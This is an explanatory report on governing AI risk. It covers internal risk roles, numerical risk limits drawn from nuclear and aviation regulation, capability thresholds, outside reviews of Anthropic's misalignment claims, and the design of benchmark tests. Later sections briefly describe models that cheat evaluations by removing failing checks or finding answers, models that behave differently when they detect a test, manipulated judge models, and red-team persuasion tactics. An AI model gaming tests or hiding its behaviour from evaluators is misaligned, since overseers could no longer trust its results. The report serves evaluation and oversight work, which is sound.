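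The link between the fine-tuner and the tutoring company is weaker still. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on 6,000 dialogues uses a tiny fraction of that. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, yet this threshold would free the fine-tuner from the documentation duty, and the tutoring company would have to secure the information by contract. The AI Act requires such a contract for high-risk systems, which include some that schools use, but not for AI products in general.

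### Responsibility inside a company

Even when it is clear which company should act, somebody in that company has to have the job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the allocation of responsibility within an organisation as a practice of risk governance and gives the EU Code as an example. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, developers of the most advanced models commit to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk:

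| Responsibility | Task | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check their work, including by conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
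| Assurance | Tell the supervisory board or independent body whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The Code presumes that a developer fulfils the measure if it adopts the arrangement in the right-hand column in a way that suits its risks. A developer may use another arrangement if it covers all four responsibilities. In a small company, one member of the supervisory board may take on most of the oversight.

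This closely resembles the "three lines of defence" common in banks, where the business manages its own risks, a separate function checks the business, and internal audit checks both. Barrett and colleagues highlight this model, one of NIST's suggestions, as a way to challenge decisions and reduce groupthink. For example, a head of product who is late with a release might drop the hardest questions from a safety test. A chief risk officer with no release to deliver has less reason to let this pass. If she lets it pass anyway, an internal auditor can find the missing questions and tell the board committee.

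The firmest rule in the measure is that the person who monitors risk must not also run the research or products that create it. Much of the rest relies on words like "suitable" and "appropriate". Even the firm rule seems to allow a chief risk officer to report to the head of research, who may then decide her pay, because she would not be running research herself.

The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, addresses questions of this kind. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. The study interprets the measure by the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It also considers two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, which holds that a rule should have a practical effect. For the chief risk officer, the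 ordinary meaning permits the arrangement, but the purpose of the rule is a strong argument against it.

The study also relates the measure to good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a list of priorities and a detailed checklist for developers. A checklist makes the measure easier to audit but does not change the Code's wording. The European Commission study covers two neighbouring measures, on resources and risk culture, in less depth. Resources deserve as much attention as job titles, because a chief risk officer without staff, computing power or access to test results cannot monitor much.

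The experts who led the drafting of this chapter of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. Neither the tutoring company nor its fine-tuner would be among them. The tutoring company would instead use prEN 18228, which has its own clauses on management duties and staff competence.

Outsiders have begun to check developers for similar roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses criteria that include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, a central risk team, an internal audit function and a board committee on risk. A developer can meet most of these criteria by describing the roles in its framework, even if its risk officer has never managed to delay a release.

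## Estimating risk and deciding what is acceptable

Under prEN 18228, the tutoring company set its own limit on badly handled conversations. In aviation and nuclear power, public authorities publish the figures they use to judge every firm. A standard for language models could borrow such figures, but only if its drafters know exactly what each one measures.

### Figures from aviation and nuclear power

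The best-known figure comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which in 1988 set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. A failure is catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert this to one event in 114,155 plane-years, counting a plane-year as a full year of continuous flight. The figure covers only failures of the aircraft itself, not events such as hijackings.

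Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two risk boundaries. It considers a risk above the upper boundary unacceptable, and its inspectors do not seek further improvements when a risk is below the lower one. The British figures here are from ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft that takes its limits for individuals from older government guidance.

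| What the figure counts | Unit | Upper boundary | Lower boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic aircraft failure (US) | Per flight hour | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | None |
| Death of a worker (UK) | Per person per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a member of the public (UK) | Per person per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people (UK) | Per site per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

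The units of a risk limit are easy to get wrong. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues give the British limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 "per plant-year", but ONR applies them to one person's annual risk of death. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it each year. On average, the plant would kill one of them every ten years. A limit of one death per 10,000 plant-years would be a thousand times stricter.

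A limit per person also works badly for a product with very many users. A chatbot with 500 million users could keep each user's risk of death at one in a million a year, which ONR would regard as broadly acceptable, and still cause 500 deaths a year. ONR has a separate measure for accidents that kill 100 or more people, partly because such accidents can have regional or national consequences. A standard for language models would likewise need a limit on total harm.

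An annual risk figure can be low even when it includes a short dangerous period. Under ONR's draft, inspectors should not accept a brief duration as the only justification for a higher risk, or a case that relies solely on averaging the risk over a longer time. The same rule would make sense for anyone who switches off a model's safeguards for a short test, as AISI did in July 2026.

### As low as reasonably practicable

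British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if they already meet a numerical limit. The nuclear industry usually calls this keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a firm has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. It may reject a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

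The tutoring company had reduced its badly handled conversations to 0.8 a year, which was within its limit. Under ALARP it would still have to consider what more it could do. Suppose a second detection program would prevent half of the remaining cases, and the company values preventing one case at £20,000. The program is worth £8,000 a year, and under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the company would not pay more than that. ONR has no formula for gross disproportion, but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten, which came from evidence given to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. If the company's risk counted as high, it would have to buy the program at any price up to about £80,000 a year.

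The ALARP duty is law, whereas most of ONR's numerical targets are policy. A plant whose risk exceeds the upper boundary may therefore keep running, but only if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a clear plan to reduce it later. If the risk is below the lower boundary, the operator must still make any reasonably practicable improvement, though inspectors will not press for it.

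The principle of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) suits language models in one respect, because people can often say what more a firm could do even when they cannot estimate the risk. But the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects firms to start from "relevant good practice", meaning controls that it recognises as satisfying the law, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop these. If AI developers could define good practice by what their competitors do, a weak safeguard would become acceptable as soon as enough of them used it.

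### Why likelihood is hard to estimate

Suppose criminals make ten attempts a year to shut down a hospital's computers, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of harmful events is

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year.

Then a new language model comes out. It attracts people who previously lacked the skills, so there are 20 attempts, and it helps them enough to raise the chance of success to 2%:

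20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year.

The model has doubled both factors, which quadruples the risk. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from just under 10% to about 33%.

A capability test informs only part of one of these factors. The chance of success might itself be the product of four stages:

| Stage of the attack | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
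| Getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing software that locks the files | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Spreading it without detection | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Destroying the backups | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A coding test could support the change from 0.2 to 0.4 if it resembles a real attack, but it would not measure how many people will try one or how well hospitals protect their backups. The calculation also leaves out severity, so an attack that delays some appointments counts as much as one that closes an emergency department.

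Past cases would not help much. At the original rate, there is about a 37% chance of a decade without a successful attack. Even at the higher rate, two years out of three pass without one, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model. ONR likewise notes that rare and severe accidents are hard to quantify because there is limited historical experience of them.

Adversaries create a different problem, because they react. If hospitals improve their backups, criminals may threaten to publish patients' records instead. When someone finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards and posts it online, both the number of attempts and their chance of success may rise. ONR does not use its risk-based framework for security decisions, because an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately and numerical estimates do not suit deliberate acts. Instead, it makes a qualitative assessment of the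 threats, how attractive and vulnerable the targets are, and the possible consequences. Applying nuclear risk figures to the misuse of AI would therefore go beyond what the nuclear regulator itself does.

When data are sparse, a firm can ask experts to estimate the risk. If they can agree only that there will be 10 to 40 attempts a year, each with a 1% to 4% chance of success, the expected number of harmful events is between 0.1 and 1.6 a year. If the acceptable limit is 0.5 a year, the same evidence could justify releasing the model or withholding it. A standard should therefore require firms to report the range and their assumptions, because a single number would hide the disagreement.

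The rates of common errors are much easier to estimate. The tutoring company can estimate from a sample that its assistant mishandles 5% of serious conversations, although estimating very low failure rates takes far more tests.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Most developers of advanced models avoid estimating likelihood and rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk management standards. The companies mostly described catastrophic scenarios in words, seldom connected their thresholds to probability and severity, and gave few reasons for choosing those thresholds. Anthropic was one of the most explicit, explaining that it had loosely modelled its levels on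 US rules for handling dangerous biological material. It was unclear whether the same level represented the same amount of risk in biology as in AI research.

In the hospital example, a risk threshold might be 0.2 successful attacks a year, and a capability threshold might be the ability to write file-locking software without expert help. If every hospital improved its backups, the risk would fall, but the model would still exceed the capability threshold. The risk would probably rise if the developer moved the model from a programme for vetted users to a free public app, even though its capabilities would be the same.

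Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test for an ability before release and act on the result without first estimating how many criminals there are. But they work poorly for harms such as discrimination, which a model's performance may not reveal. OpenAI's 2025 framework was narrower still, because it covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The requirement that a risk be measurable is odd, since it lets a company leave out a serious risk that nobody has found a way to measure.

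Companies can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two risks, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. The first threshold soon caused disagreement. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

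On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration.

Using a forecast is sensible, because a company that recognises a threshold only after crossing it has no time to prepare. But outsiders cannot rerun a forecast as they can a test, and another company could use an optimistic one to postpone its safeguards. A standard that permits forecasts should require developers to record each one with its date and evidence, so that others can later compare it with what happened.

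### From a tolerance to paired indicators

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, proposed a way to connect capability thresholds to risk in February 2025. A developer following their framework would take these steps:

1. Identify the risks. The developer uses the published literature and also has testers search for new dangers without a fixed list. It may exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model.
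2. Model each risk as a chain of events, like the four stages of the hospital attack, and estimate the probability of each.
3. Set a risk tolerance, preferably as probability times severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can combine a described scenario with a probability, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
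4. Translate the tolerance into pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator, such as a test score, tracks the danger, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.
5. Put the safeguards in place and keep measuring both indicators during training and after release. If the controls fall short, the developer stops development until they are good enough.

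The tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. In the hospital example, let B be the number of successful attacks a year without the model, A the number that the model adds without safeguards, e the share of A that the safeguards prevent, and T the tolerance. The developer needs

B + A(1 − e) ≤ T.

With B = 0.1, A = 0.3 and T = 0.2, the safeguards must prevent at least two thirds of the added attacks. A stronger model that added 0.6 attacks would need safeguards that prevent at least five sixths of them. If the best available safeguards prevent only half of the added attacks, the developer cannot accept a model that adds more than 0.2. Campos and colleagues think developers are often limited by the available safeguards in this way, because few exist for the most serious risks, so developers mainly have to limit capabilities.

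The framework's fictional example uses Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60%, the developer must protect it against theft at "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The example is incomplete, because a criminal who can use the model through a public app doesn't need to steal it. The developer would also need an indicator of misuse by customers, such as how many times a month users get around the safeguards. The framework provides for such indicators.

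The weakest step in estimating risk is inferring the damage a model could cause from its test score. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts, over several rounds, which task a model would have to perform to raise a crime group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. A benchmark built from such tasks would have a clear practical meaning but would still depend on the experts' judgement. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk within the tolerance.

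The EU Code of Practice is less demanding. Under it, developers of the most advanced models commit to defining measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add other measures, including risk estimates.

| | Campos and colleagues | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A tolerance with a numerical probability | Risk tiers based on capabilities |
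| Form of the risk estimate | Probability in numbers; severity in numbers or words | A score, matrix or probability distribution, in numbers or words |
| Allowance for error | Tests designed to give an upper bound on capability | A safety margin |
| Looking ahead | Predict which risk thresholds the next model will reach | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |

Under the Code, developers can give forecasts as ranges of dates or probability distributions, and they must explain their assumptions. The safety margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and users who get around the safeguards. These requirements are useful, but a developer can still estimate a risk as "moderate" without giving a number.

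Safety margins can also do harm. ONR warns that overly cautious assumptions about severe accidents may lead a firm to conclude wrongly that no further improvement is worthwhile, and it wants firms to compare realistic estimates with its limits. A developer should therefore report its best estimate of the risk and its safety margin separately.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Some developers consider a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. In the hospital example, the total risk is 0.4 attacks a year, and the marginal risk is 0.3 compared with a world without the model. If a competitor already offers a model that leads to 0.38 attacks a year, and the new one would mostly replace it, the marginal risk is only 0.02. OpenAI used the concept explicitly in its 2025 framework, and Microsoft also referred to it. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers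 compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models.

There are serious arguments for using marginal risk. If a model only repeats information found in any library, withholding it protects nobody. Total risk also depends on criminals, hospitals and other developers, none of whom the firm controls. If total risk is already above the tolerance, a strict limit would block even a new model that made attacks less likely. Marginal risk is also easier to study, because researchers can compare the results of a group given a model with those of a group given only the internet.

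A limit on added risk lets risk accumulate when the baseline moves with each release. If each new model may add 10% to the risk of the best model already on sale, ten releases can raise the risk to 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times its starting level, even though every release passed. Competition makes this worse because each company's release raises the baseline for the others.

European transport regulation uses a similar principle, called GAMAB from its French initials, which requires a new system to be at least as good as the existing state of the art. This prevents the risk from rising, unlike a rule that allows a small increase each time. A new train usually replaces an old one, but people often use a new language model alongside existing ones, especially if anyone can download the old models.

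A standard could let developers use marginal risk if they also reported total risk against a fixed baseline, such as the internet as it was before a stated date. This comparison will become harder to estimate as the date gets further away, but even a rough estimate would show a rise of 2.6 times.

### The evidence behind a claim of low risk

Anthropic claimed in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably contain lesser problems. If such severe misalignment did exist, however, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe,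 so the argument depends heavily on the company's ability to detect misalignment of this kind.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

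Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

Those who agree that the risk is "low" disagree about why, and the reason affects how long the claim remains valid. If a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, the next model may not be safe. A standard should make developers state how far a low estimate depends on what the model cannot do, what it is disposed to do, and what the safeguards would stop. An estimate that depends on a lack of ability should lapse when a more capable model arrives.

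Developers should also have to show that their methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. One way is to train a model to misbehave and check whether the usual assessment catches it. Anthropic has some evidence from deliberately adversarial training processes, but from this alone it concludes only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

Verbal estimates are hard to compare over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". The later change to "low" suggests that the company now sees more risk, but the two reports do not cover exactly the same question, and readers cannot tell from the words alone whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold. A standard could at least assign each phrase a range of probabilities that applies to every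 developer.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that it is too early to verify companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too. The main objection is that some evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that it could accelerate other developers.

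The terms of METR's November review offer a partial solution. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers then know at least how much they must take on trust. A standard could require this disclosure in every outside review without forcing anyone to publish instructions for an attack.

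### Who should set the level

Campos and colleagues want regulators to use a democratic process to decide how much risk is acceptable, as in aviation. Until that happens, they want developers to consult the public and then set and publish their own risk tolerance, because a developer that releases a model without one has still accepted some level of risk, and outsiders cannot see what it is. Developers know their models best, but they earn money from a release while other people bear much of the risk.

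Others would ask the public more directly, for example through panels that include the people affected. A panel could usefully decide whether a tutoring assistant should ever discuss self-harm. It would struggle more to choose between 0.2 and 0.1 attacks a year as the acceptable limit when experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

Standards committees already decide indirectly how much risk is acceptable. When a committee sets the maximum length of a kettle's cord, it accepts that some people will still be scalded. But it can draw on long experience with kettles, which it lacks for large language models, and its experts have no mandate to decide how many deaths from a cyberattack a country should tolerate. Cotra argues for technical standards that apply across the industry and internationally, since a strict limit in one country would give little protection against a model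 developed in another.

In British nuclear regulation, the law imposes a general duty to reduce risk, the Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes the figures it uses to judge safety cases, and the operator chooses its own detailed criteria and has to prove its case. This division seems best for severe harms to people who never agreed to the risk. A public authority would set the limit, a standard would fix the units, baseline and evidence, and the developer would have to show that its model stays within the limit. For ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer about a refund, a firm can reasonably set its own limit if it publishes the figure, because customers who dislike it can go elsewhere.

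## Designing and running tests of language models

Someone has to measure whether a model stays within the limit on a risk, whoever sets that limit. Two recent documents describe how to do this with automated benchmarks, in which a program or another model marks the answers. NIST released the first, a draft called AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST has not yet issued a final version. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, completed the second document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It builds on the NIST draft and gives more detailed advice to outside evaluators.

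Both documents are voluntary, but together they cover most of the steps that an evaluation standard would have to turn into requirements. As an example, suppose the software firm has corrected the clinic chatbot's answer that a patient on warfarin could take ibuprofen, and the clinic hires an evaluator to find out whether the chatbot now gives safe advice on medicines. The figures for the clinic are invented.

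### Purpose and definition

The evaluator first needs to know what decision the test will inform. The clinic wants to decide whether patients can use the assistant without a nurse reading each answer first. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French evaluation institute INESIA recommends working out in advance which results would change the next step. The clinic therefore writes down before the test that it will keep the nurse if more than 2% of answers are unsafe. If it chose the limit afterwards, a manager who wanted to launch could see a rate of 2.6% and set the limit at 3%.

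Next, the evaluator needs to define "safe advice". They might count an answer as unsafe if following it would lead a patient to take a medicine, dose or combination that the clinic's pharmacists would forbid, or to delay urgent care. The definition also needs to state what the test doesn't cover. This clinic treats only adults, so the test leaves out children's doses, and nobody should later cite the results as evidence about children.

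The International Network recommends measuring the parts of a skill separately. If a medication assistant safely handles 99% of questions about doses, 99% of questions about side effects and 60% of questions about drug combinations, its average is 86%, even though it mishandles 40% of the questions about combinations and could endanger a patient taking warfarin. The evaluator should also count how many answerable questions the assistant answers, because an assistant that always replied "ask your pharmacist" would be safe but useless.

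Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. NIST gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on a model's accuracy at answering maths problems. It would be easy to test the assistant's medical knowledge and mistakenly report the result as a measure of its safety.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured how large this mistake can be in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who could use any method they liked. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always act on good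 suggestions. The models were of GPT-4o's generation. A newer one may be better at asking for missing details, but a clinic can't establish this by giving the model a harder exam.

### Three methods for three questions

The evaluator can test advice on medicines in several ways, and each method answers a different question.

| Method | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmark | "Which painkiller is the safest first choice for a patient on warfarin?" with four options | Does the model know the fact? |
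| Graded free answers | "my backs killing me can i take nurofen, im on blood thinners" | How often is the advice unsafe when patients ask in their own words? |
| Red teaming | A tester claims that a doctor has already approved the ibuprofen, or mentions warfarin once and returns to the painkiller 20 messages later | Can somebody make the assistant give unsafe advice, and how? |

The same assistant could choose paracetamol in 98% of the multiple-choice questions, give unsafe advice in 9% of free answers, and yield to a determined tester within an afternoon. These results are compatible. In the free answers, the assistant has to recognise that Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen and that "blood thinners" might mean warfarin, whereas the multiple-choice question states both facts.

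Red teaming can't produce a failure rate for ordinary use, because the tester looks for the worst cases. If six out of 40 attacks succeed, the software firm has six faults to repair, but the clinic doesn't know how often patients will come across them. A benchmark uses fixed questions, so it can miss faults that a tester would find by following up on a hesitant answer. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, a proposal for an ISO/IEC testing document, treats the two methods as complementary for this reason.

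People are tempted to rely on multiple-choice questions because they are cheap to mark. The International Network warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar point in AI 800-2, that automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less well for tasks that are subjective or involve a person. Advising a worried patient is closer to the second kind. The clinic could use multiple-choice questions to reject weak models quickly, then spend most of its money on testing free-text answers and on red teaming.

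### Choosing and writing the questions

The International Network tells evaluators to begin with a survey of public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they should record what it measures, read some of the questions and check whether the difficulty suits the purpose. It also helps to compare the model with people. A rate of 2% unsafe answers would seem less worrying if the clinic's nurses, answering the same questions by telephone, made mistakes in 4%.

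Public test questions can leak into training data (contamination), so a model may answer them from memory. Shanchao Liang and colleagues tested for this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), using a popular benchmark of software bugs. They asked models which file contained a bug, giving them a description of the bug but not the code. The best result was 76% on the benchmark's own projects and 53% on projects outside it. The gap suggests memorisation but does not prove it, since the models may simply have known the benchmark's projects better.

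Medical exam questions are widely available online, so the clinic's assistant may have been trained on the questions used to test it. A simple check is to replace the drug in a familiar question with one that calls for a different answer. If the assistant still gives the original answer, it has probably memorised the question. Keeping questions private also helps, but a provider that receives them during testing may store them and later train on them. The evaluator therefore needs a contract that prevents this, as well as a password on the file.

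A benchmark is saturated when so many models do well on it that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. In late 2025 Google reported a score of 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a difference of about one question.

A saturated benchmark doesn't help choose between two good models, but it can still serve as a minimum requirement. If every serious model warns against taking warfarin with ibuprofen, a clinic should reject one that doesn't. An evaluation standard should therefore base its rule on saturation on the purpose of the test and not ban easy questions altogether.

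No public benchmark contains the clinic's own leaflets or the way its patients write, so the evaluator collects 400 anonymised questions from the clinic's telephone records, and two pharmacists independently write down what a safe answer must contain. The International Network's document covers only evaluations that already exist and does not help with building a new one, which is a serious gap for a firm with an unusual product.

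### The protocol and capability elicitation

The protocol is the full set of procedures for the test, including the wording of prompts, the settings and the marking scheme. The evaluator must settle it before the final run. If the clinic is comparing two assistants, it must use the same questions, marking scheme and grader for both. The operator's instructions to each assistant may differ, because a prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another. The International Network distinguishes marking, which should always be comparable, from generating answers, where the right amount of uniformity depends on the test's aim.

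The test must also resemble real use. Patients will use the whole system, including its filters and the clinic's files, so testing the bare model would miss the outdated leaflet. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has written separate advice, summarised by UK AISI, on testing systems rather than models. It recommends realistic test environments and measures of both the result and how the system reached it.

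A model's test results can depend on which company serves it. Some providers round the model's numbers to save computing power, or limit how much text it can handle at a time. The evaluator should record the provider and compare a few early results with published scores, since a large discrepancy may mean that the provider is running a degraded copy.

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what a model can do. It matters most where a low score would be reassuring, for example in a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI researchers raised the amount of text an agent could process during an attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Its performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. A test that stopped at 10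 million tokens would have underestimated what the model could do for an attacker, who needs no special skill to pay for more tokens.

The clinic faces the opposite danger, that a test will overstate how well the assistant usually performs. This will happen if the software firm runs the test at the highest reasoning effort and then sells the product at a cheaper setting, so the evaluator must use the settings that patients will get. A standard could handle both cases by requiring the evaluator to state whether the test measures the most a model can do or its normal performance, and to justify the settings accordingly.

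Adjusting prompts can also make an assistant appear safer than it is. Suppose the firm tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions on the same 100 questions, and every version actually gives safe answers 90% of the time. Luck alone will move each score about three points up or down. If luck affects each version separately, the best of the 20 will probably score about 95%, and the firm will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

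To prevent this, the International Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators use two to five questions to see how the model behaves, 70–80% to adjust the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% once, for the final result. The network describes failing to keep these sets separate as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It calls the percentages only a rule of thumb, and they suit the clinic poorly because the evaluator plans few adjustments and needs a precise final figure. A better division is five questions for exploration, 95 for adjustment and 300 for the final run. A standard should require separate sets but not fix their proportions.

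### Running the test and checking the grader

The evaluator starts with a small trial run, because finding a fault in the test code after ten questions wastes less work than finding it after 300. For the final run, the evaluator needs to record every question and answer, the versions of the model and the test, the settings and the grader's comments. Repeating each question several times shows how much the answers vary.

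A language model usually grades the answers. It receives the patient's question, the assistant's answer and a rubric that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each grade. The International Network wants evaluators to check such graders against human judgement on a representative sample.

Suppose the grader marks 24 of the 300 answers as unsafe, or 8%. The pharmacists then read a random 100 of the 300 without seeing the grades:

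| | Pharmacists: unsafe | Pharmacists: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 6 | 2 |
| Grader: safe | 4 | 88 |

The grader and the pharmacists agreed on 94 of the 100 answers, but the grader missed four of the ten unsafe ones. A grader that approved every answer would still have agreed with the pharmacists on 90. A standard should therefore require test results to include the share of unsafe answers that the grader misses, and should not accept overall agreement alone.

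The evaluator can also use the sample to correct the result. The grader found eight unsafe answers in the sample and the pharmacists found ten, so the evaluator adds the difference of two percentage points to the grader's overall 8% and gets an estimate of 10%. Statisticians call a refined version of this method prediction-powered inference. The method needs a sample with enough unsafe answers. If the assistant fails in one answer out of 200, a sample of 100 may contain no failures. The pharmacists can then write some unsafe answers and see how many the grader catches.

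An answer's style can also affect a grader's judgment. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Francisco Eiras and colleagues tested models that researchers commonly use to judge whether an answer is harmful. When they changed only the style of the answers, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate manipulation made some judges pass every harmful answer. The clinic's evaluator should therefore include dangerous advice written in a calm, professional tone among the planted answers, because a language model is likely to write it that way.

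Human answer keys contain errors as well. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. An agent that solved a task and was rightly confident could be marked wrong because of an error in the key, and so appear overconfident. In almost every case, the agents appeared better at predicting their own failures when the researchers used only tasks that had passed a check.

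The model that grades a test may also become unavailable. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, used a model as a judge when it tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) warns that the test stops working if the company that runs the judge withdraws it. A clinic that wants to compare this year's result with next year's could save a set of answers with human grades and use it to check a replacement judge against the old one.

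### Inspecting failures and reporting

The pharmacists now read all 24 answers that the grader marked as unsafe. Six are fine. In 11, the assistant failed to recognise a brand name, and in five it relied on the outdated leaflet. The last two seem to recommend ibuprofen because the test program cut them off before the words "unless you take warfarin". This is a fault in the test, and both answers are safe when the test is rerun with a longer limit.

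That leaves 16 confirmed unsafe answers, and the pharmacists' sample suggests that the grader missed about 12 more among the 300. The evaluator's best estimate is therefore 28 unsafe answers, or about 9%, so the clinic keeps the nurse. The software firm learns more from the causes than from the rate, because replacing a leaflet takes an afternoon, while teaching the assistant brand names may take weeks.

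Reading transcripts can also reveal that a model has cheated. The International Network mentions models that searched for a benchmark's answers online, removed failing checks or found solutions left in the test environment. Blocking internet access prevents some of this, but it makes the test less realistic if the product normally searches the web. Evaluators then have to decide which problem is worse and record the decision.

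Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A run of 300 tidy questions about drug combinations, for example, is a strong clue. Some models produce reasoning that mentions a possible test, and evaluators can report how often this happens. But a model may also detect a test without mentioning it, and no established method measures how often that occurs.

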